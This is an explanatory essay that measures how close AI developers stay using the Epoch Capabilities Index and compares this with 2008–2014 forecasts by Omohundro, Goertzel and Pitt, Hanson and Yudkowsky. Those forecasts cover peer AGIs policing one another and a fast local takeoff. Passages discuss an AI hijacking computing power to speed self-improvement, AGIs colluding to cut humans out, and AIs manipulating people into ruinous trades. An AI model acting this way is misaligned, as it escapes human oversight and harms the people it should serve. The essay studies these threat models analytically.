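# The multipolar AI frontier since 2023, compared with early forecasts of many AGIs and of a fast local takeoff

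## The question, and how a lead in AI is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Between about 2008 and 2014, when nobody had anything close to one, people who thought about AGI disagreed over how it would arrive. Some expected different groups to build many systems of similar strength. Others expected a single system to pull ahead of all others and stay ahead.

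The answer seemed to matter a great deal for safety. If one system ends up far stronger than all the others, nobody can stop it or undo its builders' mistakes, so safety depends almost entirely on whether that system has the right goals. Some forecasters thought that if there were many systems of similar strength, each would have to take the others into account, much as firms and states do. That hope assumes both that capabilities stay close and that closeness produces restraint. Several companies could stay level for years and still cut corners to keep up with each other. Measurement can settle much of the first assumption but very little of the second.

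"Takeoff" usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. A fast takeoff lasts weeks or less, and a slow one lasts years. A takeoff is local if it stays inside one system or project and leaves all others far behind. A fast takeoff is more likely to be local, because rivals have hardly any time to copy a project that needs only weeks. But a fast takeoff could happen in many places at once if every company had the same decisive technique, and a single project could also pull ahead slowly.

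A world is multipolar when several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest. Parity is a narrower term for closeness in capability between the leading systems, or between the companies that build them, and it means little unless the measure is specified. Followers can get closer to parity by building on other people's work, for example through open-weight models or distillation. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities.

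A lead in AI is commonly stated as either a score gap or a lag. The score gap is the leader's score minus the follower's on a given day. The lag is the number of months since any model first reached the follower's present score. Both measures require scoring the models on the same benchmark, which someone has to build.

### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually scored from 0% to 100%. A single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring a lead over several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

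The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get around this. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks, joined into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single capability number C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the model's expected score on the benchmark is

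score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, and scores climb more gradually with capability if the tasks range from easy to very hard.

No model has results on every benchmark, so the method links benchmarks through the models they share. Suppose an old model has results on benchmarks X and Y, and a newer one has results on Y and Z. Their scores on Y show how far apart the two models are, which helps to estimate how hard Z is compared with X, even though neither model has results on both. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, jointly estimating the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. They left out models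 with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does stretching the scale while shrinking the slopes to match. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, so a score such as 151 has meaning only relative to other scores. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain was associated with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.

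Giving each model a single number is a strong simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted equation still accounts for about 81% of the variation on average. But its errors follow a pattern, and two models with the same ECI can be good at different things. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, where Google's Gemini models do better than predicted.

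Epoch AI estimates confidence intervals for its scores by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples the existing benchmark results at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and refits everything each time. If a model's score varies widely between refits, it depends heavily on a few results, and its interval is wide. The intervals account for uncertainty about which results happened to be available, but not about whether the benchmarks test the right things.

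### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. In Epoch AI's table it has an ECI of 151.60, with an interval from 148.44 to 159.28. The first closed model (one whose developer does not release its parameters) to score at least that high was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with a score of 153.45 and an interval from 150.79 to 161.36. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

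That holds only if no earlier closed model was as good as Kimi K2.6. None in the table scored as high, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, from 7 October 2025, came close at 150.21. That is only 1.4 points below Kimi K2.6's 151.6, well within the uncertainty, and if the two are treated as equal, the lag is over six months. A few closed models from 2025 also have no score, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and two models from Elon Musk's company xAI, Grok 4 Heavy and Grok 4.1. If Grok 4 Heavy, which came out on 10 July 2025, would have scored above 151.6, the lag would be more than nine months.

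The intervals for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap for most of their length, but this doesn't establish a tie. The same table gives GPT-5 an interval from 146.38 to 157.62, although Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 by definition. Much of that width probably comes from the whole scale shifting between refits, which moves all the models together without changing their order. Epoch therefore compares models within each refit, and treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. This is a lenient threshold. The average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 is four months on this test, but six if the open-weight model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's.

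### Turning points into months

A popular shortcut for estimating the lag is to divide the score gap by the yearly trend at the frontier. Epoch AI puts that trend at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the best model in the table was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, which was 6.13 points ahead. Dividing 6.13 by 15 gives 0.41 years, or 4.9 months, which is almost exactly the lag.

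The agreement is partly luck. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Later in the year Epoch AI refitted the index with new results, and most scores shifted a little. The lag hardly notices any of this, while the shortcut swings by months:

| Scores used | Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Kimi K2.6 | Gap in points | Gap ÷ 15 a year | Lag behind Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
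| Earlier fit | 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.73 | 151.60 | 6.13 | 4.9 months | 5.0 months |
| Earlier fit | 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.35 | 151.60 | 7.75 | 6.2 months | 5.1 months |
| Later fit | 20 April | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.55 | 151.00 | 7.55 | 6.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Later fit | 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.71 | 151.00 | 10.71 | 8.6 months | 5.1 months |

The lag and the shortcut differ because the frontier rises in steps, one release at a time, rather than in a straight line at its average speed. The lag depends on when the leaders passed the follower's level. The shortcut estimates how long the frontier would take, at average speed, to cover the gap between the follower and today's leader. A strong new model immediately widens that gap, but it doesn't change the date on which the frontier first passed 151.6.

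The speed of progress is also uncertain. The refit gives 14 points a year for reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long stretch of text before they answer. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points on the public one, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 16. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the data. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, performed best overall, but several accelerating curves also did well, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise rate. They reported that the speed-up shows mainly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. At the pre-2024 trend of 8 points a year, the original 6.13-point gap would equal more than nine months.

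The score gap would be a better measure than the lag if one project began to race away from the rest. While a follower releases nothing new, its lag grows by one day per day, however fast the leader improves, so the score gap would widen long before the lag looked alarming. Even the score gap might be too slow, though. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually took two to three months to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, so a takeoff that lasted only weeks could well be over before the index registered it. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without acceleration.

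### Three limits on any such comparison

Saturation is still a problem, though a milder one. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, while the early benchmark WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The equation therefore predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The difference is ten percentage points because both models are on the flat upper part of the curve. The newest benchmarks have the opposite problem because most models still score near the bottom. As a result, the leaders' scores are often the least certain. In the Epoch AI refit, the interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to the fixed point at 150, is 2.3 points wide, compared with 6.4 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more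 aggressively, in which case their true gap is larger than the index shows.

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and it warns that leading labs sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The five-month gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.6 is the time between their release dates. The real lead was longer if Google had its model working long before November and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 as soon as it was ready, and shorter if only Moonshot waited.

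Finally, a small gap in score is not evidence that power is evenly spread. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, has an ECI of 148.22 in the earlier fit, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, has 147.43. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took more than eighty times as much computation. Epoch marks the Grok figure as speculative, and Kimi K2.5 could draw on six more months of improvements in methods. Two companies can therefore score within a point of each other while one has far more computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a company can run at once and how large a successor it can train. The index doesn't measure any of this, nor does it measure the speed and price of the models or a company's money and influence over governments.

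## The early forecast of many roughly equal AGIs that check one another

Two groups of writers arrived separately at the idea that many AGIs could coexist without any of them taking over. In 2009 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro sketched social contracts among powerful AIs. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building the open-source AGI system OpenCog, turned his sketch into a recommendation in 2012. The economist Robin Hanson argued from late 2008 that AI projects would copy and buy so much from one another that none would get far ahead, and that law and markets would keep the peace. Events could prove Hanson's forecast wrong, but Goertzel and Pitt mostly gave advice, which would not be refuted if the world ignored it.

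### Contracts that the participants enforce

In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, a talk to a Bay Area AI group on 22 February 2009, Omohundro asked whether new technologies would bring more cooperation or more conflict. In his slides he assumes, without argument, that the future will hold a complex ecosystem of humans, AIs and hybrids, some designed to cooperate and some not. For such a world he wants social contracts that the participants enforce themselves and that stay stable against malicious members, accidental runaway, collusion and deception. The contracts should also preserve human values such as human rights and property rights.

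Omohundro's simplest example of a contract is driving on the right. Once everyone does it, nobody gains by driving on the left, so the rule needs little enforcement. Changing it takes a coordinated switch, like Sweden's on 3 September 1967. Most of the contracts that matter for safety are harder to keep, because a member who can take from others often gains by doing so. Omohundro looked for remedies in biology and society, such as the immune systems that deal with cancer and the police and courts that deal with criminals.

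Omohundro proposed that AIs monitor each other and that groups of them enforce their social contract. The monitors also need monitoring, and members who fail to punish a violator should face punishment themselves. These rules can make a contract very stable, but they don't make it good. Omohundro notes that some social contracts go against every member's preferences.

He adds that the contract must limit the maximum power of any individual and prevent certain kinds of collusion. Both requirements follow if members' power can be added together. Nine of ten equal members can act against the tenth, but if one member holds more than half of the total power, all the others together are too weak to bind it. Likewise, if six of ten equal members collude, the other four are too weak to bind them.

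Omohundro argues that even powerful AIs with no concern for each other would have reason to negotiate such an arrangement, because conflict would be ruinously wasteful. A lone superintelligence would arrange itself compactly to save energy. Two in conflict would each make their own structure as complicated as possible, so that the rival had to waste resources on sensing and predicting it. He named this drain on both sides "Mutually Assured Distraction". The weaker side gets some protection because posing a hard problem takes less computation than solving it. This assumes P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

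The argument is weak. P ≠ NP implies only that some instances of such problems are hard, whereas the weaker side would need a way to produce hard instances on demand with little computation. A rival with vastly more matter and energy might also be able to destroy the weaker side without predicting anything. Omohundro seems to have been unsure too. He listed two open questions in his slides for a talk that January, *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI*: whether the side with more matter and energy wins, and whether two entities of different power can coexist. He repeated both questions in February.

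He suggested practical tools such as source code that AIs can reveal to each other, surveillance with provable limits on what it collects, and systems with provable limits on what they can do. He expected that people would need AIs to design these tools, and said they would have to trust those AIs. This brings back the original safety problem, though perhaps in an easier form, since a design tool can be far less powerful than the systems it helps govern.

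### Goertzel and Pitt's community of AGIs

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that any method could guarantee that an advanced AGI would act for human benefit, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. Their seventh suggestion (section 4.7) is to "create a mutually supportive community of AGIs".

Goertzel and Pitt credit Omohundro with the idea that the dynamics among "roughly equally powerful agents" could reduce the risk. This goes further than his slides, where he asks for a cap on individual power but doesn't say how unequal the members can be. Goertzel and Pitt's central claim is that if one AGI in a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics starts to go "off the rails", the others will be in a position to correct it.

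Equal power lets the other AGIs correct one that deviates, and similar ethics gives them a reason to try. AGIs with unrelated values might not mind what the deviant was doing, or might join in. But similar AGIs can also share flaws, and if all of them have picked up the same one from the same design or the same teachers, none of them will see anything to correct.

Goertzel and Pitt next consider the objection that a community of AGIs might just be one AGI with a community-like internal design, which would make their proposal a guess about which design is safest. They reply that the AGIs would live among people and other software, and that the idea of separate AGIs has some substance if they consistently present themselves to the outside world as separate entities. This reply is limited, because copies of one program could present themselves as separate and still all fail in the same way at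 the same time. For a system of checks, it matters much more whether the members fail independently.

Their third condition is that the AGIs can inspect and understand much of the contents of one another's minds. The ideal would be something like Cyc, a long-running project to write down knowledge as explicit logical statements in a standard vocabulary. One copy of Cyc could follow another's reasoning fairly easily. But Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that most AGI researchers doubted such a fully explicit system could ever reach advanced AGI with feasible computing power. OpenCog mixed explicit logic with less readable parts resembling neural networks. Its designers planned a mechanism named Psynese to translate one copy's thoughts into another's mental language, but had not yet built it. They expected the translation to be subtle, since each copy would learn concepts from its own experience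 that might have no compact equivalent in any shared language. Today's leading models are neural networks, which are far less readable than Cyc.

### Time to respond

The fourth condition comes from an exception that Goertzel and Pitt make themselves. They write that a society of AGIs is "no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'" while its ethical principles shift, because the other members would no longer have the power to defend their values. Both changes are needed to defeat the community, since the others can deal with a member whose ethics shift while its power stays ordinary, and they may not need to act if its power grows sharply but its ethics stay the same.

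"Hard takeoff" roughly means a fast takeoff, though writers set different time limits for it. Goertzel and Pitt mention visions of an AGI rising far above human level in days or even minutes. In their survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report that Goertzel and a co-author had elsewhere set the limit at months. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves count any takeoff that lasts up to a few years as hard.

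Goertzel and Pitt partly answer their own exception. The runaway member starts as one node in a largely homogeneous community, where the others still control their own resources. It may have trouble subverting them before they mount what the paper calls an "immune response or social reprisal". Whether the others succeed depends on how fast the outlier grows compared with how fast they notice, agree and act.

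If one AGI's power grows exponentially, having more AGIs to check it adds little time to respond, while slower growth gives them much more. As a rough calculation, suppose a community has 100 equal members, and one begins to double its power at regular intervals while the rest stand still. It matches the other 99 combined after about 6.6 doublings, which is more than six months if each doubling takes a month, but less than a week if each takes a day. Enlarging the community to 1,000 members adds only 3.3 doublings.

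This makes another of Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions essential to the community. In section 4.4 they recommend that the early stages of self-improvement go slowly and involve people and other AGIs. An AGI would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others before modifying itself. They accept that consultation may slow self-improvement. A builder who leaves out this motivation may therefore gain ground on those who include it, so the condition is hard to maintain among competitors unless they have some way to enforce it. Goertzel and Pitt also advise starting serious AGI work early, because they think slower computers and poorer tools would give the study of AGI ethics more time to keep up.

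Section 4.7 ends by comparing OpenCog with BitTorrent and Bitcoin. If OpenCog ran on many volunteers' machines, someone might try to corrupt it by injecting knowledge. BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, has a similar problem with users who download without contributing, and its client programs guard against them. Bitcoin uses cryptography to secure payments without a central bank. Both networks keep working as long as most nodes behave as the designers intended, and Goertzel and Pitt consider it very unlikely, though not impossible, that one participant in a huge network could take over enough of it to matter.

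The comparison to Bitcoin assumes that no participant holds a large share, which is the point in dispute. It also makes policing look easier than it probably would be. A computer can quickly check a Bitcoin payment against fixed rules, but no comparable rule shows when another mind's ethics have shifted.

In this section, Goertzel and Pitt describe what a society of roughly equal AGIs might do if someone created it, but they don't predict that AGIs will be roughly equal. In the next section they consider nearly the opposite, a single "AGI Nanny" with the power to police the human world and prevent anyone from building highly advanced AGI too soon. They see no reason in principle why it couldn't work, although they worry about how it could come to power ethically and whether it would behave as planned.

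### Goertzel's dispute with the Singularity Institute

Goertzel had defended a gradual approach to AGI before, in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). The essay argued against a position he attributed to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation co-founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel had for a time held the title of its director of research.

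Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the institute's claim that anyone who built advanced AGI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He could find no clear statement of the argument, so he reconstructed it from four premises. The first was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people. The second was that human values are fragile, so getting them roughly right isn't enough. The third was that hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI passes some level of intelligence. The fourth was that a hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably friendly design will very likely produce an AGI with no respect for humans' right to exist. Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and had seen no careful argument for the other three.

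He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected the path to that level to be somewhat gradual. He therefore wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and helpers for scientists, and to study their ethics as well as their abilities. Humanity could then choose to go ahead, pause or build an AGI Nanny. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people who might use early AGIs for destruction.

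If Goertzel was right, people would have time to learn before the dangerous threshold. His argument doesn't show, and he didn't claim, that several projects would reach the threshold together. One project could approach it gradually, years ahead of everyone else, and then take off.

### Hanson's forecast of shared gains

Hanson predicted that gains would spread. He gave his reasons in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, who thought a single AI could outgrow the rest of the world within weeks. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

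Hanson started from ordinary industrial competition, asking how much better the best product would be than the second best or the average when several firms race to make the next generation of something like a mobile phone. He expected larger gaps where firms start with unequal resources, where past wins make the next win easier, and where quality depends on a few crucial choices. He expected smaller gaps where information leaks, where competitors share standards, and where firms depend on each other for inputs or own shares in each other. As historical evidence, he contrasted early life, when one form seems to have wiped out all others, with farming and industry, whose rewards spread much more widely. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

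He also expected that with more competitors, the best would exceed the second best by less but the average by more. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. With three competitors, the best is on average 8.5 points above both the second best and the mean. With ten, it is only 5.4 points above the second best but 15.4 above the mean. The race at the top can therefore be close while many projects are far behind. This result depends on the bell curve, however. If a few crucial choices occasionally produce enormous wins, the leader's margin over the second best can stay the same or even grow as more competitors join.

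Hanson applied this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small modular ones. He considered a case where a large community of developers with real customers mostly follows common standards and shares content, and where AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, so that architecture matters little. He concluded that AI as a whole could still advance very fast under those conditions, but that a local takeoff, with "one AI project zooming vastly ahead", would be "pretty hard to imagine".

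If architecture mattered a great deal, his conclusion would no longer follow. He considered twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness and so helping it find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), but he thought even that would be nowhere near enough for the scenario Yudkowsky feared. He also saw little sign of such insights in AI research, which he thought kept reusing a few architectural ideas in systems with far too little content.

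Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools to help it build better tools and in 1968 gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if any small group was going to race ahead by improving its own tools, it should have been this one. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this was because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. The case is suggestive, but Yudkowsky's scenario depended on computers doing the research themselves, which Engelbart's never did.

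Hanson was partly wrong about where AI's content would come from. He admired Cyc and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Today's language models get much of their ability from training a general architecture on enormous amounts of text. But Hanson also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of the content humans have accumulated, and a model trained on that much human writing roughly does. Yudkowsky had objected that differently designed AIs could not easily trade what they had learned. This objection matters less if every developer can draw on much the same text, and if followers can distill a leader's model without access to its internals.

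Much of Hanson's picture of a peaceful machine economy concerned emulations, software copies of individual human brains, which he thought might well come before AI designed from scratch. He also thought it worth watching for a transition, some time in the next century, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. He expected this transition to take several years, which would make it a slow takeoff.

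### Restraint by law and markets

If gains were widely shared, there would be many strong AIs and many strong developers, and Hanson needed a separate argument for why they would behave. He observed that people cooperate on a very large scale with strangers whose values they don't share. He thought they do so because they dislike risk, their values conflict mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and institutions enforce mutually beneficial deals. He wanted AI developers to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for harm their creations caused. Developers and insurers who feared such costs would test the systems and slow down where necessary. Developers who feared losing the race could buy shares in each other or exchange information.

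He developed the legal side in *Prefer Law to Values*, an October 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that someone choosing a country to retire to would care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respected property and kept predation in check, and that humans should approach far more capable robots in the same way. The crucial condition is that the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with people. Robots that set aside the law to rob humans would then endanger their own protection from each other.

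In 2010 Hanson responded to the philosopher David Chalmers in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, also on Overcoming Bias. He recommended that people and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and that institutions treat them as similarly as possible. He argued that large-scale peace depends much more on the ability to make commitments and monitor key acts than on empathy or similarity. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he compared the expected conflicts with AIs to the familiar ones between generations.

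Hanson's version requires less than Goertzel and Pitt's. The AIs needn't share the same ethics or read each other's minds, as long as others can observe what they do. But the law still has to be stronger than any one party, and an AI far ahead of the others could ignore the courts. Hanson's case for restraint therefore depends on his forecast that capabilities will spread.

Critics doubted that law would be enough even among equals. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs would find it easy to agree to cut humans out of the system, and Hanson answered that this would be hard to do while preserving the institutions that protected the AIs from each other. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that people would gain far less from trading with AIs that have other goals than from AIs that wanted them to flourish. That may well be true, and it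 is a reason to prefer AIs with good values, but it doesn't show that law would fail.

Sotala and Yampolskiy raise more serious problems. AGIs could respect property rights and still manipulate people into ruinous trades. They might also have no economic use for people, as happened with many of Britain's working horses. The number of these horses fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, because the work of many was no longer worth the cost of their feed. Competition among many AGIs might also favour those least burdened by goals such as respect for human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integrating AGIs into society would require a slow takeoff and strong enforcement. People could not keep up with the enforcement themselves, so they would first need AGIs with reliable values to do it.

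Most of these objections do not refute Hanson's claim about the AIs themselves. A stable legal order among AGIs could protect each of them from the others and still serve humans badly. Omohundro tried to rule this out by making human values a requirement of his contracts, while Hanson relied on the AIs' interest in keeping a single law for everyone.

### How many people predicted rough equality?

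Few did. Hanson predicted that gains would spread, under conditions that he spelled out, but he gave no figure for how close the leading projects would stay. Omohundro took a world of many AIs as his starting point. Other writers of the period predicted parts of the picture:

- J. Storrs Hall, in Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, argued that an AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to improve itself alone, because otherwise the rest of society would leave it behind. Once there was a community of AGIs that could trade with each other, however, the whole community might improve rapidly and leave humans behind. This is a forecast of many AGIs, though trading partners can be very unequal.
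- Francis Heylighen thought it exceedingly unlikely that a single stand-alone computer would become superintelligent. He expected superintelligence to come from the combined system of people, computers and the internet, which he called the global brain.
- Mark Waser, according to Goertzel and Pitt, linked greater intelligence with greater cooperation and considered friendly AI essentially inevitable. On that view restraint doesn't depend on parity at all.

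Anyone testing these ideas therefore has to choose the thresholds. The table restates the main claims so that evidence could count against them.

| Claim | Source | Kind of claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI project gets vastly ahead of the others | Hanson | Forecast, if developers share standards and content and architecture matters little | One project's lead keeps growing although developers share widely |
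| Leaks, shared standards and trade keep gaps small | Hanson | Forecast | Rivals stay far behind even after a leader's methods become known |
| Law and liability restrain developers and AIs that don't share values | Hanson | Forecast and recommendation | Competitors cause serious harm and courts or insurers impose no real cost |
| Roughly equal AGIs with similar ethics correct one that goes off the rails | Goertzel and Pitt | Recommendation, with a prediction if people follow it | AI systems of similar strength overlook a peer's misconduct or join in |
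| Correction works better when AGIs can inspect each other's minds | Goertzel and Pitt | Prediction about design | Access to a peer's reasoning doesn't help AI systems to catch misconduct |
| A community can't stop a member whose power soars while its ethics shift | Goertzel and Pitt | Exception, with a partial answer | Weaker systems contain such a member in time |

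## The early forecast of a fast local takeoff

Yudkowsky stated his side of the dispute with Hanson most plainly on 1 December 2008. He thought AI would probably, at some point, make a fast, local jump in capability, which he called "FOOM". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The system that made the jump would be "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could soon produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

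Hanson agreed that an economy run by AIs would grow much faster than today's. But in a remark quoted in the wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, he doubted that one system could outgrow everyone else combined. According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky saw a more than 10% chance.

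Ten days after stating the claim, Yudkowsky loosened its time scale, writing that his core argument would still hold if the jump took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before. Two years would also give rivals time enough to copy the leader, so he had to explain why they would fail.

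### Self-improvement that feeds on itself

Natural selection built the human brain, and human brains then built science and technology. But scientists have not yet used science to redesign their own brains, so human thinking has worked in roughly the same way for thousands of years. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own thinking. For example, if its programmers ask for a better way to store memories and it finds one, it could install that method in itself and work on the next problem with a better mind.

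In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total after t years is y = mt. If the investor reinvests it, growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt) if y starts at 1.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones on average, the pile's output falls to about 0.25% of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.0006, output rises about 400-fold. He expected self-improving AI likewise to either stall almost at once or improve explosively. Eurisko, a 1980s program that could modify some of its own rules, had improved itself a little and then stalled. He thought steady growth at a pace comfortable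 for humans was very unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

He took evolution as evidence that returns don't diminish much below the human level. Natural selection had acted on hominid brains with roughly constant force, and progress hadn't slowed. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so the step up to human intelligence didn't require a hundred times more hardware.

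The equation doesn't imply that growth must either stall or explode. As a reader objected in the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, m can take any value, so the doubling time could be an hour or ten years. Other simple feedback laws give even slower growth. If the growth rate depends on the square root of y, for example, y eventually grows with the square of time, which is neither a stall nor an explosion. Yudkowsky didn't think that such equations could describe a real AI, and made only a qualitative prediction. When another reader said that this left him unable to rule out a takeoff of six months, he replied that one can estimate how small a target an asteroid must hit without knowing its exact path, and that human speeds are a small part of the enormous range of possible speeds. The same reader had a good answer. People would do all the early work of improving the AI, and it would depend on the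 human economy for parts even after that, so the starting speed would be a human one.

Yudkowsky also described how a slow AI could suddenly speed up. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make its planned improvements, but it rents or hijacks 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty, and each one now helps a much larger system. But he expected the real explosion only when the AI could match human researchers at AI theory, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject.

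Hanson accepted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor in growth. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and growth rates had made sudden, lasting jumps only three times. One more factor was unlikely to cause a jump unless there was some special reason to expect it. He preferred concepts that economists had already tested on many cases of growth, and thought Yudkowsky had invented his for this argument. Yudkowsky thought past growth was a poor guide because it had never included an AI redesigning its own mind.

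### A few insights or a great deal of content

Yudkowsky held that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, and that architecture depends mostly on deep insights. He thought a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a human. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he estimated that about ten insights were still missing. If he was right, a small team could find the last of them and gain an overwhelming lead before anyone else noticed.

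Hanson's main reply was that minds need a lot of accumulated content. In 2010 he also compared minds to cities. He cited an estimate that the land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and attributed most of that value to how the city is organised, which nobody fully understands. If someone found a deep theory of cities, they could in principle design a far better one, attract everybody to it and use the profits to take over the world. Hanson thought nobody fears this because a city works well only when thousands of details are right, and he expected the same to be true of minds.

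He also estimated how much a single AI would have to improve to overpower the world. He rounded the world's population to ten billion, the nearest power of ten, and reasoned that the AI would need roughly ten billion times the capacity of one person. That takes about 33 doublings from human level, and the AI would start below human level. The estimate treats a superintelligence as a very large crowd, but Yudkowsky thought that one much better mind could do things that no crowd of ordinary minds could.

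### Why the gains would stay in one place

Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs each form their own concept of an apple when they first see one, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if both run the same source code. AIs with different architectures would find it even harder to exchange what they had learned. Hardly any two of the designs proposed at the AGI conferences he had attended could have shared anything directly. He expected developers to give each new program standard examples and let it relearn everything for itself.

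The same barrier would apply to improvements in an AI's code. A change that helps one design may be useless to another. Some general insights would be worth selling, but the buyer would have to understand and work out how to apply them. An AI that could do this could already do AI theory, so the explosion might begin before such a market existed. People would be worse off than any AI, since nobody can install an upgrade in a biological brain.

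Hanson thought Yudkowsky was looking at an immature field. New technologies usually appear in many different designs, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, before settling on a few that work. He expected the same to happen in AI, which would remove the barrier to sharing.

### What changed in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report reprinted with the debate, Yudkowsky recast the argument as a question about returns on investment, asking how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He had concluded that historical analogies contradict each other too much to settle this, but he proposed using past cases such as the evolution of the brain to set lower bounds on the returns.

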